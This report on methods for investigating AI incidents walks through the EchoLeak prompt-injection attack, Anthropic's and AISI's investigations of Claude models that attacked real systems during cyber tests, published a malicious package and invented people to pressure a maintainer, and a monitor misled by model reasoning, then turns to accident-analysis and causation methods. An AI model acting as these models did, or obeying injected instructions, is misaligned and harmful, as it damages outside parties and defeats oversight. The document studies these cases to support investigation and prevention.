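Four questions help distinguish between misuse, misalignment, honest error and a faulty environment. Investigators can answer the first question from the records, but they usually need replays to answer the others.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Did the user ask for this act? | Misuse, if the user meant harm | Misbehaviour, with its explanation still open |
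| Does the system also do it for a harmless request? | The user's malice was not needed, so look at the system and its surroundings | The malicious request probably was needed |
| Does it stop when someone corrects the false information? | Honest error, caused by a faulty environment | A disposition becomes more likely |
| Does it stop when told plainly that the act is out of bounds? | Unclear instructions contributed | Strong evidence of misalignment |

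An investigator who relies on only one of the answers can be misled. In particular, an agent that stops when told may still be at fault, because it may have had no authority to do what it was doing.

The questions also work for an attack in which the model went wrong. EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. As Ezell and colleagues describe it, an attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the model reveal the recipient's confidential data, without the recipient doing anything. Researchers reported the weakness, and Microsoft fixed it.

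An attack of this kind is misuse by an outsider, because whoever wrote the email asked for the leak. It is also misbehaviour, because neither the user nor Microsoft authorised the leak. For the harmless-request test, an investigator would give Copilot the same work with an ordinary inbox. If nothing leaked, the hidden instructions were necessary. The investigator would then restore the malicious email and mark its text plainly as coming from a stranger. Ezell and colleagues give two possible cognitive errors. Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Marking the text would probably prevent the first, which is an honest error, but not the second. Public advisories don't show which error occurred. To find out, an investigator would need the activity logs, the model's reasoning and the records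 of Microsoft's defences before and after the fix.

### Anthropic's first diagnosis

Anthropic has published the fullest example of such an investigation, and it changed its mind along the way. In July 2026 the company searched 141,006 records of cybersecurity tests of its Claude models and found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

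The three models behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company that shared its fictional target's name. In four separate runs it attacked that company, even after recognising that it was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for software in the Python language. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
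- An unreleased research model lost contact with its target and attacked a stranger's system instead, but stopped when it recognised a real company.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a test.) There was a reasonable case for this. The people in charge of the models had told them something false about their situation. Exercises of this sort often include realistic details, so a realistic target isn't clear evidence that something has gone wrong. The models pursued only the goal they were given, and the newest one stopped on its own.

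The Mythos 5 case was already hard to classify. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. Anthropic treated this as a mistaken belief, but said the lengths the model went to fell short of ideal behaviour.

By 31 August Anthropic had changed its position. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment issues. The full reassessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), followed on 9 September. It named the two issues as *biased reasoning* (interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action) and *recklessness* (continuing with a task even when this could cause harm). Anthropic wrote that it should not have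 made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model said it believed.

The company had found all three incidents by 24 July. California's law requires a report within 15 days for incidents it covers, and a report filed on that schedule would have contained the July diagnosis.

### Reading the reasoning and asking questions

Anthropic first examined the chain of thought. In it, Mythos 5 described what it found as part of the simulation in 72% of cases, did not address whether it was real in 27%, and clearly identified evidence of the real internet in three cases (1%). Anthropic then showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether each piece came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the pieces real.

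This suggests that the model could recognise the evidence but did not do so in the middle of the task. The gap between 1% and 79% overstates the bias, because Anthropic asked the copies the question directly, while the original had to raise it unprompted. The research model allows a fairer comparison, because it spent part of its run deliberating about this question. It labelled 31% of the evidence as real, still far below the 66% for a fresh copy.

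A model's written reasoning may also leave out what drove its action, and it can mislead the reader. When Anthropic tested an automated monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning convinced it that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. A human investigator could be misled in the same way, and would be wise to read the actions before the reasoning.

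The second method was to stop a transcript partway, insert a question and see how the model answered. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan, it acknowledged in up to about 88% of answers that its actions might affect real systems. By action 250 of nearly 1,900, the figure had fallen to about 15%. The model also acknowledged this more often, in 27% of answers rather than 13%, when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read. When it admitted a small chance of real harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

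Anthropic warns that the wording of a question changes the answer, and some of its own questions were leading. The research model conceded at least some bias in every answer, but in the question Anthropic had just accused it of explaining away evidence. Opus 4.7 claimed to be authorised in 75% of its answers. When asked who exactly had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, it conceded every time that it had none. These answers are better evidence that a model's account is unstable than of what the model believed during the attack.

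### Resampling as a causal test

*Resampling* means re-running a model many times from a chosen point in the incident transcript, often with one thing changed, to see whether it acts differently. Another program simulates the outside world's responses. If an edit changes how often the model takes the harmful action, the edited item probably mattered. The method doesn't depend on the model's account of its motives being accurate.

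In the most telling experiment, Anthropic cut the Mythos 5 transcript just before the model committed to the PyPI plan and added technical signs that the internet was real, such as genuine-looking certificate information. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its permitted environment stayed at about 45%. If the model had acted this way because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made the conduct less common.

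Stronger interventions did work. When Anthropic added one line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. In another experiment, Anthropic reminded the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. When the reminder was the last thing in the transcript, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays. It stopped in 55% when one step of its own work followed the reminder, 45% with two steps and 40% with three. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model continues a course of action mainly because it has already begun it.

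The other two models responded to different things.

| Model | What Anthropic changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | Engaged with the real company's system in about 69% of replays |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing an established business | About 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a banner forbidding access | About 23%, nearly all of it only reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note forbidding access | 0% |
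| Research model | Nothing | Backed off in 5.5% of replays |
| Research model | Made the company look fictitious | Backed off in 0% |
| Research model | Put a statement that the company was real into its reasoning | Backed off in 100% |

Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real, so more proof of that made no difference. Permission mattered, but the model had assumed it and almost never checked.

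The figures for the research model undermine one reason for the July diagnosis. Anthropic had been reassured that its newest model stopped by itself. But when the company replayed the moment where the model had stopped, the model backed off within ten actions only about one time in 18. It might well have stopped later, since each further step gave it another chance, but the original outcome was partly luck.

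Resampling has weaknesses too. Simulated responses may be unrealistic, and a replay that starts partway through includes the model's earlier actions, so some of the misconduct may just continue what the model had already started. Anthropic also used language models to classify the results and couldn't check all of them by hand. The comparison between 11% and 88% is still more reliable than either figure alone, because the same classifier scored both versions of the experiment, and if it was too strict or too lenient, that would affect both.

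Anthropic says it trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. For this question, the resampling results seem stronger, because a model with biased reasoning is an unreliable source on its own bias. The July diagnosis had already gone wrong by relying on the model's account.

### Looking inside the model

*Interpretability* methods examine the numbers inside a model while it works. Anthropic used two such methods. A natural language autoencoder turns a pattern in these numbers into a paragraph of ordinary text. The template lens measures how closely the pattern resembles the average pattern that comes before a particular word.

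Mythos 5 called the environment simulated in its reasoning at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's text suggested that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding reasoning did. In sentences that called the environment simulated, the template lens detected activity associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, against 8.2% in comparable text.

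These results are weak evidence that the model had doubts it never wrote down, because autoencoders can produce false descriptions and the difference between 8.2% and 11.6% is small. Some of the autoencoder's texts describe the model as "building a justification for continuing", but the model was then writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated, so the phrase may just describe that argument. Anthropic calls the results inconclusive by themselves, and a regulator should not base a finding of dishonesty on them.

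### Recreating the incident

Replays show how a model behaves from one point in one transcript. To find out whether the behaviour was more general, Anthropic built new simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person, in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

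Those percentages don't predict behaviour in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke misconduct and nobody knows how often real tasks are impossible in this way. In all the harmful runs, the model also treated its surroundings, or the people in them, as fake, correctly in these exercises. The comparison between models is more useful than the rates, because the models all faced similar exercises and Mythos 5 behaved much worse.

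Swapping models within the original transcripts gives a more mixed picture and shows that a newer model isn't reliably safer in every situation. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan, it held back on the next step in about 23% of replays, while Opus 5 always held back. But on the research model's transcript, at the point where that model turned on its target's neighbours, Opus 5 almost never held back.

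### An outside check

The company that built the models supplied nearly all of this evidence and had an interest in both diagnoses. A separate incident offers a partial check. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times in July 2026 with several companies' models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included such actions. In the worst case, the agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but he refused.

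AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so nobody had falsely told the agent it was offline. Some prompts contained a different mistake, which led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. AISI reports that this mistake does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents with correct instructions sometimes acted the same way.

In work for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then tested the agent's motives (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). An agent on a long task periodically writes a summary of its work so far and continues from that. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm someone and was out of scope. After 16 edits, it still attacked in every replay. It mostly stopped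 only when the researchers also added a section ordering it not to attack, and even then it attacked in three of 25 replays.

This appears to conflict with Anthropic's result, in which a single factual line reduced the original action to 0%. That result could support the July diagnosis that Mythos 5 was mistaken, since a clear enough correction stopped the action. But a mistake is hard to accept as the whole explanation, because the agent in the AISI experiment kept attacking even while its answers showed that it could draw the right conclusion. Some of the difference may come from where the information appeared. Anthropic put its line in the newest output the model had received, while the AISI researchers put theirs in a summary of earlier work. That would fit the finding that a scope reminder becomes much less effective after three steps.

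Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap between answers and actions in six of the seven models they compared, including two from OpenAI. The size of the gap depended on the question, and when they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models, all from Anthropic. So the disposition is not unique to Mythos 5, though it seems to be worst in that model.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents with access to the company's transcripts and staff. Lemieux and Abouzeid list that review as under way. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a separate METR publication that readers could easily confuse with it. It was based only on Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication.

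### Why both diagnoses can be right

An incident can be both an operational failure and an alignment failure, because a misconfigured network is a fault in the model's surroundings and doesn't rule out misalignment in the model itself. In July, Anthropic treated the two as competing explanations by asking which one the incidents were closer to. It was right that there had been an operational failure, but wrong to use that as a reason to discount misalignment. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. In September it described the configuration error as the proximate cause, and the misaligned behaviour as a second failure that the error had exposed.

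The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic reasons gives the same answer for Mythos 5. The false statement about internet access was an extrinsic reason, and an agent with no other evidence would have made an honest mistake. But Mythos 5 had plenty of contrary evidence, which copies of the same model could interpret correctly, so its reason for continuing was at least partly intrinsic.

How much the model and its environment each contributed differs between incidents, and a single diagnosis would hide this. In September Anthropic also described a fourth incident, which its first search had missed, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model broke its own target by accident, recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to abandon it, but a fault in the test software prevented this. It tried seven more times to give up, and also broke into a stranger's computer.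 The environment explains much more of this incident than it does of Mythos 5's behaviour, though being unable to quit did not force the model to break into the computer.

In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that people had lumped together different failures when discussing the summer's incidents at several organisations. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta connected their tests to the internet by accident, and AISI did so deliberately. He thought the common factor was that nobody was monitoring the tests.

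### Replaying the power-company agent

The developer of the power-company agent can use the same method. Its engineers could, for example, replay the agent 50 times under each of four conditions, starting just before it left the billing network.

| Condition | Replays in which the agent enters the supply systems |
|---|---|
| Everything as it was | 45 of 50 |
| Corrected network records | 40 of 50 |
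| Corrected records, and an authorised maintenance job in place of the gang's order | 38 of 50 |
| Corrected records, the gang's order, and a notice that the supply systems are out of bounds | 5 of 50 |

Correcting the records made little difference, so the errors in them don't seem to have been the main reason for the spread. Replacing the gang's order with a harmless one also made little difference, so the overreach didn't depend on criminal intent. The notice stopped most of the overreach, so clearer limits would probably have helped, but a gang would have had no reason to supply them.

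The developer can use the result of the replays with corrected records to update its earlier probabilities of 40% for a disposition, 40% for the records and 20% for something else. Before running the replays, its engineers should write down how likely each possible result would be under each explanation. Suppose they gave the agent an 80% chance of still spreading in most of these replays if it had the disposition, 10% if the records had misled it, and 40% if the reason was something else. If the agent does spread in most of them, multiplying each earlier probability by the matching chance gives 0.32, 0.04 and 0.08, which add up to 0.44. Dividing each product by 0.44 gives updated probabilities of 73% for a disposition, 9% for the records and 18% for something else.

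The 80%, 10% and 40% are judgements, and another team might choose different figures. The engineers should also repeat the test from an earlier point, before the agent had broken into anything, in case the result only reflects its tendency to continue what it had already started. But the developer can now tell the regulator that misalignment is the most likely explanation, and show how it reached that conclusion.

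### Where the disposition came from

Even convincing replays don't explain how a model came to behave as it did. Anthropic searched its training records and found no single root cause. It did find that Mythos 5, during training on simulated websites, had sometimes justified reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that nothing was real, which was true of those websites. This happened in about 0.025% of training episodes, and the rate fell as training went on, so the training didn't obviously reward the habit.

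A clearer result came from an experiment on exercises that teach a model to accept failure when a task is impossible. Anthropic continued training a half-trained version of Mythos 5 with a wider range of these exercises, then scored it for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. It averaged about 2.8, compared with about 5.2 for the half-trained version and about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

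Anthropic had trained one candidate for Mythos 5 with early exercises of this kind and another without them. It released the one without them because employees found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. Anthropic now says that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the misalignment.

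## Tracing organisational failures and competitive pressure

Investigators cannot learn from re-running a model why people at Anthropic chose a particular candidate for Mythos 5 to release, or why the developer of the power-company agent skipped a test. They can trace such choices using methods from the study of ferry, road and reactor accidents. These methods start with the last act before the harm and work back to the conditions in which people made their decisions.

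### How organisations drift towards accidents

Accident reviews often name human error as a determining factor in 70–80% of cases. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) argued that this is partly because such errors are easy to find. People at work almost never follow written rules exactly, which is why civil servants can protest by doing so. After an accident, an investigator can therefore usually find someone involved shortly beforehand who broke a rule by doing the job in the normal way.

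Rasmussen preferred to ask what had made the normal way of working unsafe. Staff look for ways to save effort and managers press them to save money, so working practice moves towards the limit of what is safe. Extra safeguards can hide this movement, because breaching one does no visible harm while the others hold. One of his examples is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, in Belgium, in 1987. Managers had moved the ship to a route with a different kind of berth, which changed the docking procedure. The crew was short of time, and the ship was carrying excess passengers and cargo. The people who made these decisions worked in different departments and companies, and none of them could easily see how their decisions combined.

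He concluded that if someone had removed the immediate cause of such an accident, another cause would very likely have set it off later. This argument is persuasive for a ferry line that sails every day under the same pressures. It may also be true of an AI developer that hurries every release, but it is much less persuasive for a single release.

### Drawing the layers

An AcciMap is Rasmussen's diagram for tracing an accident upwards. The investigator first picks the critical event, the moment when people lost control of the hazard, and draws the physical events and actions around it at the bottom of the page. The investigator then asks which decisions made each of these possible and places each decision at the level of whoever took it, from company managers up to national government. Arrows show how each decision affected the levels below.

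In Rasmussen's worked example, a truck runs off a snowy road and its load spills into a reservoir. The lower levels of the analysis contain the truck's speed and another truck blocking the road. The higher levels contain the company's delivery schedule, the competition that influenced it, the road maintenance budget and the design rules for tanks.

The power-company case needs five layers. The table adds two invented facts: the company had linked its billing and supply networks, and no law required a test for overreach.

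| Layer | What happened there | Effect further down |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | No law required an overreach test before release | The developer could legally skip it |
| Market | A rival prepared to launch a competing agent | The developer's managers wanted an earlier release |
| Developer | Managers set an early date and dropped the test | The overreach went unnoticed |
| Operators | The gang ordered the attack, and the power company had linked its networks | The agent got in and had a route to the supply systems |
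| Model | The agent spread into the supply systems | The region lost power |

This records that the competitive pressure acted only through the developer's decision, a detail that multi-label coding loses. But each arrow is only a hypothesis until an investigator has evidence for it.

### STAMP and CAST

Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* introduced an alternative called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats an accident as a failure of control. A controller can be a person, a company or a piece of software. It acts to keep the level below within a safety constraint, and it needs feedback on whether its actions are working. It also has a *process model*, a picture of the thing it controls, which can be wrong.

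CAST (Causal Analysis using Systems Theory) is the procedure for applying STAMP after an accident. The investigator:

1. lists the events closest to the loss;
2. defines the hazard and the constraint that should have prevented it;
3. draws the controllers, with their responsibilities and their feedback;
4. asks how control failed at the lowest level;
5. works upwards, asking why each controller's actions made sense to it at the time.

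In an MIT OpenCourseWare assignment on CAST, students learn to define the hazard as a state of the whole system, not the behaviour of one component. For the blackout, "the agent was misaligned" would be a poor definition because it assumes the cause. A better one is "software that the power company has not authorised can send commands to the supply systems".

At step five, the investigator might find that the developer's managers believed the agent stayed within its task because an earlier version had. The skipped test would have given them the feedback to correct that belief. The regulator also lacked feedback, because nobody had to tell it which tests a developer had dropped. CAST is good at finding missing feedback, which is easy to leave off a diagram of events.

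Investigators have used CAST on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis. Researchers have started to use the same family of methods on AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies STPA, a method related to CAST that is used to find hazards before an accident. Both methods need the same diagram of controllers, so a developer that has drawn one before release could begin a CAST investigation quickly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reports that STPA found loss-of-control hazards in a very simple type of control system, but leaves its use on very advanced AI to future research.

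Learning from AI incidents is still at an early stage, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) leaves open whether STAMP will be as useful for AI as it has been in other fields. It also warns that a more detailed analysis will make people more likely to mistake passing it for being safe.

Another limitation of CAST for a regulator is that it deliberately avoids blame. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for certified records of what AI agents do, points out that CAST explains why and how an accident happened, while liability, insurance and regulation also require establishing who contributed and how much. An investigator can use the same evidence for both purposes, but should probably finish the blame-free analysis first, because staff who expect punishment have a reason to say less.

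### Where to stop

Every cause has earlier causes. The rival's launch led to the skipped test, and the rival may have been hurrying because its investors wanted revenue. An investigator could trace causes back indefinitely, so investigations need a rule for when to stop.

| Stop at | Likely finding on the blackout | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The last wrongful act | The gang's order, or the agent's spread | The conditions for another blackout remain |
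| The point where evidence runs out | The skipped test, if the developer withholds its emails | Whoever holds the records can limit the finding |
| A cause with a familiar remedy | The agent's training, if machine-learning engineers investigate | Each profession finds the faults it knows how to fix |
| Something that a person or body had the power and duty to change | The gang's order and the skipped test | It misses harms that nobody had a duty to prevent |

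The fourth rule is the best of these for a regulator, because it leads to people who had both the power and the duty to act. Power here means a realistic ability to act at the time. A duty can come from law, professional standards or a company's own published promises.

The rule must also cover parties that had the power to act but no duty to do so. The rival could have delayed its launch, but it had no duty to do so for the sake of another company's testing. Yet an investigation that stopped at the developer would leave out the market altogether. When the trail reaches a party like the rival, the investigator should record that no duty existed, name the body that could have created one, and stop there. For the blackout, that body is the legislature, which could have made the test compulsory.

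Before they start, investigators should also publish their rule for when to stop tracing causes. Otherwise they can keep going until they reach a culprit they dislike, or stop early to protect one they favour.

### Two reports on Chernobyl

The reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in April 1986 during a test of whether a turbine could power essential equipment while it slowed down. Within five months, an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published its first account. The *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986) attributed the accident to "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules", combined with features of the reactor that made their effects worse. The group relied on what Soviet experts had told it, and wrote that it would be surprised if every detail proved correct.

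In the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), the same group withdrew several of the alleged violations. Soviet experts had said that the rules forbade running the reactor continuously below 700 megawatts of thermal power, but no such rule existed at the time. No document prohibited running all eight main pumps at once, though some of them may have exceeded their permitted flow. The operators had disabled an automatic shutdown linked to the turbines, but normal procedure required this at low power.

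The group also had new information about the control rods, which operators push into the reactor to slow the reaction. If the rods were fully withdrawn, pushing them in could at first speed up the reaction in the lower part of the core. Engineers had discovered this at a Lithuanian plant in 1983. The chief design engineer told other plants that he would correct the fault, but he did not. The group found that the regulator above him could not resist pressure for production, and that safety culture was poor throughout the Soviet nuclear industry.

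The 1986 group had effectively stopped tracing causes at the last wrongful act, which was also where its evidence ran out. Its sources represented the state that had designed and regulated the reactor, so they had an interest in where it stopped. The explanation was also convenient for Western nuclear spokesmen, who, according to Nuclear Engineering International, repeated the emphasis on human error while assuring the public that such an accident couldn't happen in their own countries.

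In the revision, the group still considered it reprehensible that the operators changed the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power level. In Nuclear Engineering International, the plant's former deputy chief engineer later disputed part of the revision's technical account.

A Soviet commission, whose 1991 report the IAEA group reprinted, used two kinds of evidence that would also be useful after an AI disaster. Psychologists had found that Chernobyl's staff were no better or worse than staff at other nuclear plants, so unusual carelessness was a poor explanation. Soviet authorities had also modified every reactor of Chernobyl's type after the accident, which was hard to reconcile with an official account that blamed only the staff. If the developer of the power-company agent adds an overreach test to its release schedule after the blackout, that is similar but weaker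 evidence, because companies also make changes out of caution.

The 1992 group asked whether it matters which weakness actually caused the explosion, if any of several could have. It hardly matters to engineers modifying the remaining reactors, because they should fix them all, but it matters a great deal to an operator accused of causing the explosion.

### Probable cause and the Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The software determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid it. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard if doing so would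 only make an unavoidable crash less severe, and relied on the human operator to intervene. She had been watching a television show on her phone. Uber had also disabled the warning and emergency braking systems that Volvo had built into the car.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to the company's safety culture. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

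The board's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by Uber, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019). But he and his two colleagues all voted to name that last link as the probable cause. A critic at Visual Expert objected that this blamed the operator and ignored the contributing factors.

The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. But it also found that Uber had made inattention more likely by removing the second operator from its cars and rarely checking what the remaining one was doing. The board seems to have labelled the operator's failure the "probable cause" because it was so close to the harm, but readers will naturally take the label as a ranking of importance. The board's six recommendations give a different impression: two went to the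 federal road safety agency, two to Arizona, one to an association of state motor-vehicle officials and one to Uber.

In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues drew an AcciMap of the same crash before the NTSB had finished its investigation. The map contains 19 actors and 39 decisions and events, and led to 21 possible recommendations. Their account begins well before the crash, when California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars in a dispute over permits and Arizona's governor encouraged the company to test in his state instead. They suggest he hoped for economic growth. If so, competition between states to attract developers weakened oversight.

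Stanton and colleagues rated AcciMap the best of the eight methods they tried, but some of their criteria came from Rasmussen's theory, which gave his method an advantage. They also acknowledge that there is little evidence on whether different analysts would produce the same map. A large map also leaves more room for factual mistakes. Stanton and colleagues described the road as unlit and suggested better lighting, but the NTSB later reported that street lights had lit it.

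### Evidence that competition changed a decision

Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that engineers disabled the brake on Uber's car because they feared looking bad beside rivals, but other accounts give different reasons. Stanton and colleagues say false alarms could make the ride erratic, which fits the competitive explanation but doesn't require it. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that Uber was worried about radar interference between Volvo's equipment and its own. In that case, the engineers might have disabled the system even without a competitor. The crash is therefore weaker evidence of competitive pressure than it first appears.

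Complacency is another alternative explanation. Landsberg thought that Uber had removed the second operator because testing was going well and recording the car's mistakes had become easier. Pressure to produce can also exist without competition. Rasmussen included Chernobyl among accidents that grew out of cost pressure in "an aggressive, competitive environment", but the plant belonged to a state monopoly. An investigator who finds that staff were rushed still needs evidence that competition was the reason.

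In the power-company case, the most useful documents would be those staff wrote before the blackout, when nobody yet needed an excuse. Suppose the developer had scheduled 12 days for the overreach test and planned to release on 20 March. On 2 March a rival announced that it would launch on the 12th. The next day a manager moved the release to 11 March, cancelled the test and gave the rival's date as the reason in an email. This would be strong evidence that competitive pressure led to the cancellation. If the manager had cancelled the test in February, before anyone at the company knew of the rival's plans, carelessness or cost-cutting would be a more likely explanation.

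Past releases can show whether the developer tended to skip the test when a rival was about to launch. Suppose it had run the test before nine of ten releases when no rival launch was near, but before only two of six when one was. Carelessness alone would lead it to skip tests at about the same rate in both situations. The numbers are small, though, and releases that coincide with a rival's may also be larger and harder to test in time. The investigator could compare the developer with one under less pressure, such as one whose customers have signed long contracts, while allowing for differences in size and staff.

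In its first report, the developer was 60% confident that the rival's launch was a reason for skipping the test, which is odds of 3 to 2. An investigator might judge that these records are four times as likely if the launch was a reason as if it was not, which would raise the odds to 6 to 1, or about 86%. That would help little in determining whether the test would have prevented the blackout, or whether a rival's agent would have caused one anyway.

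### Public evidence from 2025 and 2026

Outsiders rarely see calendars and emails, but AI companies have published safety policies that take competitors' actions into account. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI reasons that its own safeguards prevent less additional harm once such a system is available. The company promises to announce any such change, to make sure that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and to stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's policy at the time contained a similar clause.

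If every developer has such a clause, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits this danger but does not remove it. The clause is evidence that a company accepts competition as a reason to lower its safeguards, but not that it has ever lowered them for that reason. OpenAI's promise to announce such a change helps an investigator, because if the company had relaxed a safeguard without announcing it, it would have broken its own policy and could not use the clause as an excuse.

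In February 2026 Anthropic went further and removed its commitments to pause unilaterally if its safeguards were not ready. It argued that stopping alone while less careful developers carried on could leave the world less safe. Critics said it was abandoning a promise just when competition made it hard to keep. Both accounts treat competition as a reason for the decision, though they disagree about whether it was justified. This is better evidence of competitive pressure than anything public about Uber's brakes, although companies may also find it convenient to blame their rivals. To connect the change to a particular disaster, an investigator would have to show that the old policy would have required a pause before the model's release, and that Anthropic would have followed it.

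There is much less evidence on Mythos 5. Anthropic gave usability as one reason for releasing the candidate trained without the early exercises, and a more usable model is easier to sell, so competition may have influenced the choice. To find out, an investigator would need to know when Anthropic made the choice, what its staff knew about rivals' plans, and whether they had considered delaying the release to fix the exercises.

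## Testing whether each factor was a cause

Documents and replays can show that the gang gave an order, that the agent spread without being ordered to, and that the developer rushed because of a rival's launch. They don't by themselves show whether any of these caused the blackout. The common tests of causation give the same result when every factor was needed, but different results when something else could have taken a factor's place.

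### Three tests

Under the but-for test, a factor is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The test can give the wrong answer in cases of *overdetermination*, where two or more factors were each enough to cause the harm, given the other conditions, so removing only one would not have prevented it. It can also go wrong in cases of *preemption*, where one factor caused the harm before another could.

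In *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, the legal scholar Wright (2001) defends a test that handles both cases, called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition contributed to a result if it belonged to a set of conditions that all occurred and were together enough to produce the result, but would not have been enough without it. If two fires merge and burn down a house, each is a cause, because each is a necessary part of a sufficient set that excludes the other. If one fire destroys the house before the other arrives, the late fire isn't a cause, because any sufficient set containing it would have to include the house still standing when it arrived, and the house was already gone.

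Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, objects that the NESS test leaves "sufficient" undefined. In the power-company case, for example, it is unclear whether a sufficient set must include the fact that no engineer pulled the plug. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, avoid this problem by writing the situation as equations. Each event is a variable, here 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, and an equation determines its value from earlier events. An analyst can then set one variable by hand, ignoring its equation, and use the other equations to work out what follows.

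Let X be the factor or group of factors under test, x its actual value and φ (phi) the outcome. In the version that Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposed, X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1:** X = x and φ both happened.
- **AC2:** There is a set W of other variables, with actual values w, and a different value x′ for X, such that [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
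- **AC3:** No smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

The arrow means "set by hand", and ¬φ means that the outcome does not happen. AC2 requires that the outcome would not have happened if X had been different while certain other facts, W, stayed as they were. If W is empty, this is the but-for test. AC3 excludes irrelevant additions, so "giving the order and sneezing" doesn't count as a cause.

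The 2005 version has the same AC1 and AC3, but its AC2 lets the analyst give W values that it did not actually have. It splits the variables into W and a remainder Z, which contains X and has actual values z*. It then requires both of the following:

- **AC2(a):** [X ← x′, W ← w′] ¬φ, for some values x′ and w′.
- **AC2(b):** [X ← x, W′ ← w′, Z′ ← z*] φ, for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z.

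The outcome must depend on X in some altered situation. When X has its actual value, the outcome must still happen no matter which parts of the alteration the analyst undoes and which variables in Z return to their actual values. The second requirement stops an analyst from inventing a situation so different that it creates a new route to the harm.

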